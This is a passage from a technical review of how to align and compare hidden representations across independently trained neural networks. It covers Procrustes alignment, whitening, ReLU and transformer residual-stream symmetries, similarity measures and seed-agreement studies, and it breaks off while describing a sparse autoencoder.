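Neuroscientists have the same problem when they align brain scans from different people. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* (Andreella, Finos and Lindquist, 2022) explains that the usual method applies Procrustes alignment to one person after another, so the common space depends on the order. Generalized Procrustes analysis doesn't determine the orientation of the common space either. Their method makes the solution unique by favouring transformations that combine nearby locations in the brain. Most hidden layers have no equivalent because their units have no spatial positions. A researcher comparing seeds can instead repeat the analysis with another reference run and check which conclusions about individual coordinates still hold.

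### Nonlinear differences and features that only one run has

For the last hidden layer of a classifier or language model, there is a good reason to expect a linear relationship between runs. Such a model gives label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the hidden activation for input x and g(y) is the label's vector of output weights. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels y and y₀ is therefore f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second model f′, g′ gives exactly the same probabilities, then

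f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every label. With enough labels pointing in different directions, these equations determine f(x) from f′(x) through one matrix that is the same for all inputs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that the two representations are then related by an invertible linear map. Whitening and Procrustes alignment would match them perfectly.

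Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Their construction moves whole clusters of inputs. Suppose a two-dimensional layer puts four classes at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with each class's output weights pointing towards its cluster. A second network swaps the first two clusters, along with their weights, and leaves the other two in place. No linear map takes one layer to the other, because a map that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) must also send (−1, 0) to (0, −1). Lengthening the output weights brings both networks' probabilities for the correct class arbitrarily close to 1. Their outputs become almost identical, but the canonical correlations between their representations stay at 1 and 0, averaging 0.5.

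Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between some image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They attribute these differences to a similar mechanism.

Nonlinear differences can also arise from how a network computes an intermediate result. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs A and B is true. One run might have units for "A but not B" and "B but not A", while another has units for "A or B" and "A and B". A linear readout can compute the answer from either pair. But the first pair has the same activations when both inputs are true as when neither is, and the second has the same activations when only A is true as when only B is. Each pair loses information that the other keeps, so not even a nonlinear map can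 convert one exactly into the other.

If the four input combinations are equally common, the canonical correlations are again 1 and 0. The correlation of 1 is for the exclusive or, which both runs represent. The correlation of 0 is for the remaining direction in each run, which distinguishes A alone from B alone in the first run and neither from both in the second. Procrustes alignment still pairs these remaining directions, because Q maps every direction in one run to a direction in the other. A feature found in only one run can therefore lower the measured correlation of several coordinates, since each coordinate of the reference run may contain a little of it. Whitening makes this effect independent of the feature's variance, so an unshared feature with 0.1% of the original variance lowers the average correlation as much as one with half of it.

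### Rotations that vary from input to input

Procrustes alignment applies the same Q to all inputs. Suppose two runs have identical two-dimensional activations on half the inputs, but on the other half the second run's activations are rotated by 90 degrees relative to the first's. If the activations on each half have mean zero and identity covariance, the best single Q rotates by 45 degrees and gives an average correlation of 0.71, whereas aligning each half separately would give 1.

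Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, propose a way to measure this kind of variation within one network. They whiten the activations and move an input around a small closed loop, for example by changing an image in small steps until it returns to the original. At each step, they use Procrustes alignment to estimate how the activations in the neighbourhood have rotated. Multiplying these rotations gives the total rotation around the loop, which they call holonomy. It is zero for any layer that is a linear function of its input plus a constant. A nonzero value would mean that the local rotation depends on the path, so no single change of coordinates could make all the local coordinates agree.

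The idea is sound, but their measurements don't yet show that the effect occurs in trained networks. Their estimator, as defined, compares two identical sets of activations at each step, so the best rotation is always the identity and the result should be zero for any network. The values they report are mostly around 10⁻⁷ on a scale from 0 to 1, about what rounding error would produce. In one of their checks, a loop that never left its starting point scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the real loops, which scored about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. How much rotations vary between inputs in real networks is still unknown.

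### What whitening discards

Whitening gives every direction a variance of one, so it removes the difference between directions in which the activations vary a lot and those in which they hardly vary. It also changes which inputs are close together.

Cain also varied the strength of the function-preserving changes described earlier, using the small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The strength of a change is its condition number, the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest. At a condition number of 1, where the change is a pure rotation, cosine similarities and nearest neighbours did not change. At a condition number of 20, the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity changed for about 37% of the inputs, although every prediction stayed the same.

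Whitening can stretch a representation even more. In Cain's digit classifier, the strongest direction had over two thousand times the variance of the weakest, so the whitening transform has a condition number of about 49, the square root of that ratio. With compensating weights, the classifier would still make the same predictions, but the nearest neighbours would probably change.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, calculate how much whitening changes the relative contributions of different directions. Before whitening, the k directions with the most variance contribute the same fraction of the average squared length of the centred activations as they do of the total variance. After whitening, all d directions have variance one, so this fraction is exactly k/d. The table shows the effect on models that turn images or text into vectors. CLIP models learn to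 match images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from images alone.

| Model and data | Leading directions (k) | Width (d) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 95 | 768 | 66% | 12% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, captions | 67 | 768 | 69% | 9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 68 | 512 | 67% | 13% |
| DINOv2, images | 205 | 768 | 69% | 27% |

After whitening, the average correlation between two aligned runs mostly describes weak directions, because there are more of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a measure cannot distinguish networks that match only in their strongest directions from networks that match only in their weakest. Suppose five of a layer's ten directions carry 99% of the variance in both runs. The average correlation after whitening is 0.5 whether the runs agree perfectly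 on those five and not at all on the rest, or the reverse. Without whitening, a Procrustes score that compares the matched variance with the total would be 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

### Partial whitening

Whitening can also be partial. Williams and colleagues multiply the centred activations by αI + (1 − α)S^(−1/2), where S is the activations' covariance matrix and α is between 0 and 1, and then apply Procrustes alignment. At α = 0 the activations are fully whitened, and the two steps together remove every invertible linear difference. At α = 1 the activations are only centred, so alignment removes rotations and reflections but leaves stretches. In between, a direction's standard deviation changes from s to αs + (1 − α), so strong directions stay stronger than weak ones, but by a smaller factor.

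Their supplement uses a slightly different formula, which multiplies by the inverse square root of (1 − α)S + αI. Both formulas agree at the two ends but not in between. For the strongest and weakest directions of the digit classifier, they give these ratios of standard deviations:

| α | Main formula | Supplement's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.75 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
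| 1 | 49 | 49 |

The effect of an intermediate α also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by ten changes what α = 0.5 does, but not what α = 0 does. Williams and colleagues write both formulas without dividing the covariance by the number of inputs, so with more inputs, an intermediate α whitens less under the main formula and more under the supplement's. A reported α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the overall scale of the activations.

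For any α, Williams and colleagues define the distance between two networks as the angle whose cosine is the normalised match after the best rotation. They call these distances shape metrics, after the branch of statistics that compares shapes regardless of position and orientation. At α = 0, the cosine is the average canonical correlation. Unlike 1 minus the average correlation, the angle obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from run 1 to run 3 is never more than the sum of the distances from run 1 to run 2 and from run 2 to run 3.

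When several seeds are aligned to one reference run, their correlations with the reference can put a lower bound on their correlations with each other. If two runs each have an average correlation of 0.9 with the reference, each is at an angle of about 26 degrees to it, so they are at most 52 degrees apart and their average correlation with each other is at least 0.62. It may be much higher, but two good matches with the reference do not guarantee a good match between the two runs.

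### Is variance arbitrary or real?

One reason to discard variance is that the network computes the same function when one layer shrinks a feature and the next layer compensates. Similarly, by the linear identifiability theorem, even identical outputs determine the last hidden layer only up to an invertible linear map, which can change a feature's variance.

Experiments also show that a feature's variance is a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to output two independent features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network classified both perfectly on new data and computed both outputs from its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The gap narrowed when the hard feature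 was trained first, so the variance partly reflected the order of learning. A comparison without whitening would mostly measure whether two such networks share the easy feature.

Weak directions can also contain real information. Ahnouch and Elaachak ranked 5,000 images by the length of their vectors in each of six models. The average agreement between rankings was 0.18 before whitening and 0.62 after. Differences in whitened length came mostly from the weak directions, so they cannot be pure noise, although sampling noise affects them most. The comparison was between different models, and between lengths rather than individual coordinates, so it provides little evidence about how well two seeds would align.

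Kornblith and colleagues argue the opposite, because gradient descent does not treat all linear coordinates alike. Even in a linear model, it learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, so the scale of the inputs affects the solution if training stops early. They also found that networks trained from different initializations have similar highest-variance directions, which would be surprising if each run's variances were arbitrary. Distances between hidden activations depend mainly on these directions and have proved useful in practice, for example for judging whether two images look alike. The weight decay result of Shi and colleagues also supports this view, since a penalty on large weights removed the freedom to stretch the representation in their linear autoencoders.

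These arguments are compatible. The output alone does not determine the variances, but training influences them in similar ways across runs. Variance is therefore a real property of a trained network, but an unreliable measure of how much the network uses a feature.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make the choice more concrete by relating it to how a linear readout of the layer is penalised. They fit readouts from both networks to the same random targets and measure how well the readouts agree on average. If the fit penalises only large outputs, the resulting score is the average squared canonical correlation, which ignores variance. Penalising large weights instead gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity measure that ignores rotations but gives more weight to high-variance directions.

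In the digit classifier, a linear readout needs weights about 49 times as large to read the weakest direction at the same strength as the strongest, which makes a squared penalty on those weights about 2,400 times as large. Whitening is better for testing whether two runs contain the same linearly readable information, however faintly they represent it, while keeping the variance is better for testing whether later layers can easily use that information. Running the match both ways takes little compute, and a high score without whitening but a low score with it suggests that the runs share their strong directions and differ in their weak ones.

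## When is a rotation the right transformation to allow?

The right transformation depends on the layer. In a transformer's residual stream, the vector that every block reads from and adds to, rotating the coordinates need not change the output, so allowing a rotation removes only differences in the choice of coordinates. Directly after a ReLU, the only exact symmetries are reordering the units and rescaling each by a positive factor. Even so, rotations often match the ReLU layers of two training runs better than reordering does, because independently trained networks can differ by more than these symmetries.

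### What a ReLU layer allows

If later weights read a layer linearly, they can compensate for any invertible change of its coordinates. The step that produces the layer can be much stricter. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out what different nonlinear functions allow. Let x be the column of numbers that enters a layer of ReLU units. An invertible matrix A is allowed if there is an invertible matrix B with

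ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x.

Multiplying the incoming weights and biases by A and the outgoing weights by B⁻¹ then leaves the network's function unchanged. Few matrices qualify, as three choices of x show. Here e_j is the column with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere.

1. For x = −e_j, the right side is zero, so column j of A has no negative entries.
2. For x = e_j, the left side is column j of A and the right side is column j of B, so B = A.
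3. For x = e_j − te_k with t > 0, the right side is column j of A, however large t is. On the left, a large t pushes to zero every entry for which column k of A is positive. No row of A can therefore have positive entries in both columns.

Each row of A has at most one non-zero entry, and because A is invertible, each row and column has exactly one. So A only reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Sigmoid units allow only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, also allows at most reordering and rescaling. The hidden units in a transformer's MLP blocks therefore have no exact rotational freedom either.

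Godfrey and colleagues compared random rotations with random reorderings and rescalings in a five-layer image classifier. They applied each transformation to one layer's incoming weights, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after reordering and rescaling than after rotation.

### Why rotations still partly match ReLU layers

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering of their hidden units makes the layers match. Suppose a layer has to pass on two independent, normally distributed inputs x₁ and x₂. Run A uses four units: ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Later weights can recover x₁ as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), and x₂ in the same way. Run B uses the same scheme on the inputs rotated by 45 degrees, u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

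The best one-to-one matching of units gives every pair a correlation of 0.64. Whitening and Procrustes alignment give canonical correlations of 1, 1, 0.92 and 0, which average 0.73. The two perfect correlations come from x₁ and x₂, which both runs represent linearly. The rest of each layer consists of absolute values, |x₁| and |x₂| in run A and |u₁| and |u₂| in run B. The sums |x₁| + |x₂| and |u₁| + |u₂| correlate at 0.92, while the differences |x₁| − |x₂| and |u₁| − |u₂| correlate at 0. The rotation therefore aligns the runs exactly on the linear part, which later weights use, but not on the absolute values, which are by-products of the ReLU.

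Experiments on trained networks also fall between the two extremes. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one classifier to the late layers of another trained from a different seed, and trained only a map between them. The combined network was almost as accurate as the originals with a full linear map, and lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer when the map was limited to reordering and rescaling. In vision transformers, they placed the map after each block, which does not end in an activation function, and the same limit caused large losses.

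Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared vision models across seeds and found that rotations aligned them nearly as well as linear regression. Matching units one-to-one scored lower but well above chance, so the individual units of these networks are not arbitrary mixtures.

### What a transformer's residual stream allows

A transformer keeps a vector h for each token. Each attention or MLP block takes a normalised copy of h as input, computes an update and adds it to h. Many recent models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides h by its root-mean-square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. N(h) denotes the division alone. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the rotational freedom as follows.

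1. Multiply the embeddings, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by an orthogonal matrix Q. The stream becomes Qh.
2. Rotation preserves length, so N(Qh) = QN(h).
3. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WQᵀ. It computes WQᵀQN(h) = WN(h), exactly as before.

The nonlinear functions inside a block don't interfere with the rotation Q. The reading matrix cancels Q before the nonlinearity, and the writing matrix restores it afterwards (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

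Stretching fails at step 2 because doubling one coordinate changes the root-mean-square by a different factor for each token, and no fixed weights can compensate. Procrustes alignment without whitening therefore removes exactly the redundancy in the residual stream, apart from overall scale. Whitening also removes stretches, which are real differences between residual streams.

Multiplying each coordinate by its own gain does not commute with a rotation. Folding the gains γ into the reading matrices, so that W becomes W diag(γ), solves this without changing the function or h itself. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay in place, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates remain. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five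 public models. The folded version is usually the relevant one for comparing seeds, because a network whose gains all equal 1 has the same architecture, so one run could in principle end up as a rotated copy of another. An exception is a model that uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output, since folding the last gain would change only one of the two.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of h's coordinates. This makes the direction (1, 1, …, 1) special, so the only transformations still allowed are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) restores the rotations by rewriting LayerNorm as a fixed centring matrix followed by RMSNorm, then absorbing that matrix and the gains into neighbouring weights. For recorded activations, the equivalent step is to subtract each token's average across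 coordinates before alignment. Rotations are still not allowed in models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, because the gains then act on the block's contribution to the stream.

Exact symmetry is still a poor guide to how two separately trained models relate. Sweeney fitted maps between the residual streams of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two language models from different pretraining runs, and measured their R² on held-out text. R² is the share of variance that a map predicts, and it is negative when the map does worse than predicting the mean. Reordering, with or without sign flips, scored between −0.74 and −0.72. Rotation scored 0.15, and regularised linear regression scored 0.47. These models differ in more than their seed, so two seeds would probably align better.

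### How training narrows the freedom

A network's symmetries determine which coordinates a run could end up with, but training may favour some of them. The October 2026 theorem by Shi and colleagues shows exactly which coordinates, if any, training favours in the linear autoencoders described earlier, which encode an input x as Ex and reconstruct it as WEx.

The theorem assumes that training minimises squared reconstruction error, that the data vary in every direction, and that the hidden layer has k ≥ 2 units. The data's kth largest variance must be strictly larger than the next, so that the best k directions are unambiguous. The theorem also assumes that training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no momentum, and reaches a solution with the lowest possible error.

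Let the columns of U be the data's k leading principal directions. Every best solution has E = VUᵀ and W = UV⁻¹ for some invertible matrix V, which is the run's gauge. Gradient flow keeps EEᵀ − WᵀW at its initial value C₀ throughout training. At a best solution, this gives

VVᵀ − (VVᵀ)⁻¹ = C₀.

For each eigenvalue λ of C₀, the corresponding eigenvalue s of VVᵀ therefore satisfies s − 1/s = λ, so s = (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2. The encoder stretches its representation by √s along that direction. This factor is 1 (no stretch) when λ = 0 and about 1.8 when λ = 3.

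For a given C₀, gradient flow still permits V = MR, where M is the symmetric square root of VVᵀ and R is any orthogonal matrix. The equation alone does not determine which data directions V stretches.

If the initialization draws C₀ from a continuous distribution, two runs have different stretches with probability one, so Procrustes alignment alone cannot match them perfectly. Whitening the representations before alignment removes this difference for runs on the same data, because both representations are invertible linear maps of the same Uᵀx. Under moderate weight decay, which forces EEᵀ = WᵀW, Procrustes alignment alone is enough. It is also nearly enough when the initial weights are very small, because C₀ is then close to zero.

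Shi and colleagues trained autoencoders with and without weight decay. Without it, the ratio of the largest to the smallest s had a median of 4.66, against a predicted 4.67. With weight decay, it was 1.033, as predicted. None of 48 pairs of runs without weight decay came within 0.01 of a CKA of 1 at any finite data size.

Ordinary training breaks the assumptions, since momentum and finite steps change EEᵀ − WᵀW. In image classifiers with weight decay, distances in a nine-dimensional layer before the output still matched in all 96 pairs of runs when trained on 250,000 images. With momentum, small initial weights did not work nearly as well, contrary to the prediction.

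The optimiser can also favour particular axes. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every weight. Sweeney points out that these averages can be carried over when coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, but that a rotation would require information AdamW does not store. A run that starts from rotated weights may therefore not remain a rotated copy of the original, even if the two initially compute the same function. Sweeney also interpolated between the weights of two small language models that differed only in their seed. Without alignment, the loss rose by up to 1.68 above the level expected from the endpoints. The largest rise was 0.66 after reordering the residual coordinates, and 0.42 after also flipping signs. This suggests that some coordinates corresponded one to one, even though the models could compute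 the same function under any rotation of those coordinates.

### What the alternatives assume

The methods below differ in which differences between runs they ignore and in what they return.

| Method | Differences removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation matching | Order of the units | One partner for each unit |
| Soft matching | Order of the units | Weighted partners for each unit |
| Procrustes without whitening | Rotation or reflection | Coordinates of the reference run |
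| Whitening and Procrustes | Any invertible linear map | Whitened coordinates of the reference run |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map | A prediction of one run from the other |
| Independent component analysis | Any invertible linear map, if its assumptions hold | New axes for each run, up to order and sign |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | One number |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Pairs of directions and their correlations |

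Permutation matching computes the correlation of every unit in one run with every unit in the other, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation. For a ReLU layer, scaling each column to length one before matching removes exactly the layer's freedom, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the matching should use absolute correlations, because a coordinate's true partner may have the opposite sign. When Sweeney randomly reordered and sign-flipped the coordinates of large language models, matching on signed correlations recovered only about half of the order, while using absolute correlations recovered all of it.

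Soft matching lets a unit divide its weight among several units in the other network, so it also works when the layers have different widths or when one network has a single unit for a feature and the other has duplicates.

Linear regression is the most flexible of these maps. For 512 units it has 262,144 free parameters, compared with 130,816 for a rotation, so it must be tested on held-out inputs. Regression is also asymmetric. If run a contains everything in run b plus something extra, a regression from a to b fits perfectly, but one from b to a misses the extra part.

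Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from whitened activations and chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. It finds the axes for each run without reference to another run, leaving only their order and signs undetermined. The method assumes that the activations are mixtures of independent sources that are not normally distributed. Independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal variance have the same distribution under every rotation, so ICA could not choose among the rotations.

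*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these options on independently trained models. The table gives the average distance between matched activations, divided by the diameter of the representation. "Rigid" means a rotation or reflection, plus a shift and one overall scale. Masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and one of the two pairs consists of models of different sizes.

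| Models | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Rotations align representations better than permutations in every case. For Pythia-160M and ResNet-18, a rotation gives about 80% of the improvement that a linear map gives over a permutation. ICA gives between 25% and 59% of the improvement from permutation to rotation, even though it chooses its axes without fitting one model to the other.

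The linear column fits the theory less well. Replacing the rotation with a linear map cut the error by 13% in Pythia and by more than half in both pairs of autoencoders, but the theory implies that linear maps should help most in Pythia and least in the autoencoders. In theory, the last hidden layers of two language model runs can differ by any linear map. For intermediate layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that a rotation nearly suffices if the two networks have the same outputs and their later layers roughly preserve distances, because distances in both hidden layers then nearly match those in the outputs. The autoencoders in each pair probably differ by substantial stretches, which whitening would remove. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on distances is hard to test in practice.

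### How Procrustes, CKA and CCA fared in tests

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt asked which similarity measures respond to differences that affect what a network can do. They computed Procrustes distance on activations that were centred and scaled to the same overall size, but not whitened. For CCA, they used a weighted average of the canonical correlations (PWCCA), which worked far better than the plain average. Whitening followed by Procrustes alignment gives the plain average, so their CCA results are a reason to be cautious about that procedure.

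They first compared versions of BERT, an older language model, trained from different seeds. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA and, less clearly, Procrustes distance showed that corresponding layers were similar.

Next, they deleted the weakest principal components of BERT's last layer until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between seeds. This took deleting about 55% of the components when they measured distance with PWCCA, 85% with Procrustes, and 97% with CKA. At those points, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer had fallen from 80% to 75%, 70% and 63% respectively. CKA did not detect large losses of information because the strongest directions dominate it.

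Finally, they took the most accurate network or layer in each collection as a reference, and correlated every other one's distance from it with the difference in accuracy. These are some of the rank correlations for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
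| Fine-tuning seed | Unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Procrustes was never far from the best and had the highest average across the language tests (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). All three did poorly when both seeds varied.

The advantage looked smaller in a larger comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), which ran 24 similarity measures through six tests, with 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or output between networks that differ only in their seed. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained on different proportions of random labels, with different misleading shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether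 a measure rates nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on photographs. The best possible score is 1.

| Test | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: CKA | BERT: PWCCA | ResNet-18: Procrustes | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Output difference | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
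| Random labels | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

CKA beats Procrustes in most of these rows, but no measure was best in every test. Overall, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half. Preprocessing also made a large difference for Procrustes distance, which separated the BERT models trained on random labels much better when the activations were not scaled to the same overall size, scoring 0.86 instead of 0.49. The overall size of the activations therefore carried information about how those networks had been trained.

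Both studies tested whether a single number tracks differences between whole representations. A measure can do this well without matching individual coordinates, so the results do not show which alignment is best for comparing one coordinate, such as coordinate 17, across runs.

### Which choice suits which layer and question

For a last hidden layer with a linear readout, whitening followed by Procrustes alignment is the natural choice. For a residual stream, Procrustes alignment without whitening should come first, with a whitened alignment as a second check.

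For units directly after a ReLU or GELU, the right transformation depends on the claim. A claim about individual units, such as "both networks have a unit for wheels", requires permutation matching, because a rotation can combine many units that each do something else into a wheel direction. A rotation or linear regression is acceptable for a claim that both layers contain the same information, however they divide it among units. The gap between the permutation score and the rotation or regression score estimates how much of the shared information the two networks distribute differently over their units.

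CKA and Procrustes distance are both reasonable for judging only whether two layers are similar overall, and reporting both guards against the weaknesses of either. Neither number puts the runs in shared coordinates, so comparing saliency scores of hidden coordinates across runs requires an explicit map from one run's coordinates to the other's. ICA is worth trying when conclusions depend too much on the reference run's axes, provided that repeated ICA fits to the same run give the same components.

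## How much do independently trained networks agree once they are aligned?

After alignment, the overall arrangement of activations is similar across networks, but individual features match much less closely. In an image classifier, matched coordinates correlate at about 0.8 to 0.9 across seeds. In a small language model, a tool built for one run works on another run's activations after a rotation, but individual features in the two runs correlate at only 0.25 to 0.44.

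These figures come from 2026 studies that did not whiten fully. Li and Ni standardised each column of their activation matrices, while *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* and McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) only centred the activations. The figures are therefore not averages of canonical correlations, and differences in stretch that a rotation cannot remove count as disagreement.

| Study | Networks | Preprocessing | Measure | Before alignment | After |
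|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ni | 3 ResNet-18s, CIFAR-100 | Standardised | Correlation per coordinate | 0.003 | 0.813 |
| Li and Ni | 3 ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | Standardised | Correlation per coordinate | 0.005 | 0.902 |
| *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* | 5 digit classifiers | Centred | Error in reproduced outputs | – | 12% to 19% |
| McCann | 9 Pythia-70m models | Centred | Variance explained by another run's autoencoder | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
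| McCann | 9 Pythia-70m models | Centred | Correlation per feature | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

### Image classifiers

Li and Ni trained three ResNet-18 networks with the same recipe and different seeds. For every test image, they recorded the 512 activations that feed the output layer. The correlations come from images held out from the fit, because a rotation can also fit noise. Each figure in the table is an average over all 512 coordinates and all pairs of runs.

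They call this correlation a reliability. If a coordinate's value for an image is a common value plus noise that changes with the seed, then the common value accounts for 81% of the coordinate's variance across CIFAR-100 images. Averaging aligned runs would reduce the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which they apply to other measurements, the mean of K runs has reliability Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one run. For ρ = 0.813, averaging three runs would give about 0.93.

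The rotation seems to have revealed this agreement rather than created it. Distances between pairs of images, which no rotation can change, correlated at 0.823 across seeds on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the correlation between aligned coordinates. Linear CKA, which also ignores rotations, was 0.852 on CIFAR-100 and 0.924 on CIFAR-10. Changing the reference seed moved the aligned CIFAR-100 correlation only between 0.812 and 0.814.

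However, an average over all images combines agreement about classes with agreement about variation within them. The last hidden layer of a classifier mainly separates classes. Suppose 80% of a coordinate's variance comes from differences between class averages, and two runs match perfectly on those averages. The coordinate then correlates at 0.8 between the runs even if the variation within each class is unrelated. This may partly explain why agreement was higher on CIFAR-10, an easier task with ten classes instead of a hundred. Computing the correlations within each class would show how much the runs share beyond the class labels.

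### What five digit classifiers still disagree about

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* trained five fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until they reached neural collapse. In this state, the activations for each class shrink almost to a single point, and the class averages spread out at equal angles to each other. Any two sets of ten such averages differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, so a rotation should match these networks unusually well.

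The study fitted a rotation for each ordered pair of networks and used it to move the first network's output weights into the second network's coordinates. If the match were perfect, applying the moved weights to the second network's activations would reproduce the first network's outputs. On held-out images, the headline error was about 13%, a figure that describes three of the five networks. Over all 20 ordered pairs, the error ranged from 12.4% to 19.5% and averaged 15.4%. It also depended on which network supplied the coordinates, averaging about 14% for the best and 16% for the worst.

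Sampling noise in the fit explains almost none of this error, since refitting on ten different sets of 1,000 images barely changed it. After collapse, the activations of the three networks tested spanned only 45 to 50 of the 512 directions, which left the rotation arbitrary on the rest. When the study replaced this arbitrary part with random rotations, the outputs did not measurably change, so the error comes from the directions the networks use. Part of it could be a difference in stretch, which whitening would remove.

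The study then tested whether the remaining differences are specific to each run. It applied network B's moved output weights to network A's activations, averaged the outputs over the images of each digit, and scaled the resulting 10-by-10 table to a fixed magnitude. This table is B's fingerprint in A. For each of the four possible networks, the study built a template fingerprint from 1,000 images and a query fingerprint from 1,000 others. It then subtracted the average template from all templates and queries, and matched each query to the nearest template.

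All 20 matches were correct, compared with 25% expected by chance. Only one of the 120 ways of assigning the five networks' names gives a perfect score, so p = 1/120 (0.0083), the smallest value possible in this test with five networks. Fingerprints based only on per-digit accuracy did no better than chance.

The differences are consistent but small. Before the study subtracted the average template, the nearest wrong template had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the query. A high identification rate mainly shows that the measurement noise is even smaller than the differences. Each pair's template and query also share the same fitted rotation, so a systematic misfit in that rotation could identify the pair just as well as a real peculiarity of network B. The test therefore shows that the aligned networks are not interchangeable, but it does not measure how much of the difference comes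 from B itself.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between language models

McCann studied nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, each trained from a different seed. The study recorded the residual stream, which has 512 coordinates, at seven points between the input and the output. At each point, it centred the activations and fitted a rotation or reflection to map each of the other eight seeds onto seed 1. The paper describes no held-out split, so its results after alignment may be slightly too high.

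The study measured agreement with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

1. The encoder computes the strength of each feature, f = ReLU(Eh + b), where E is a weight matrix and b a vector of constants.
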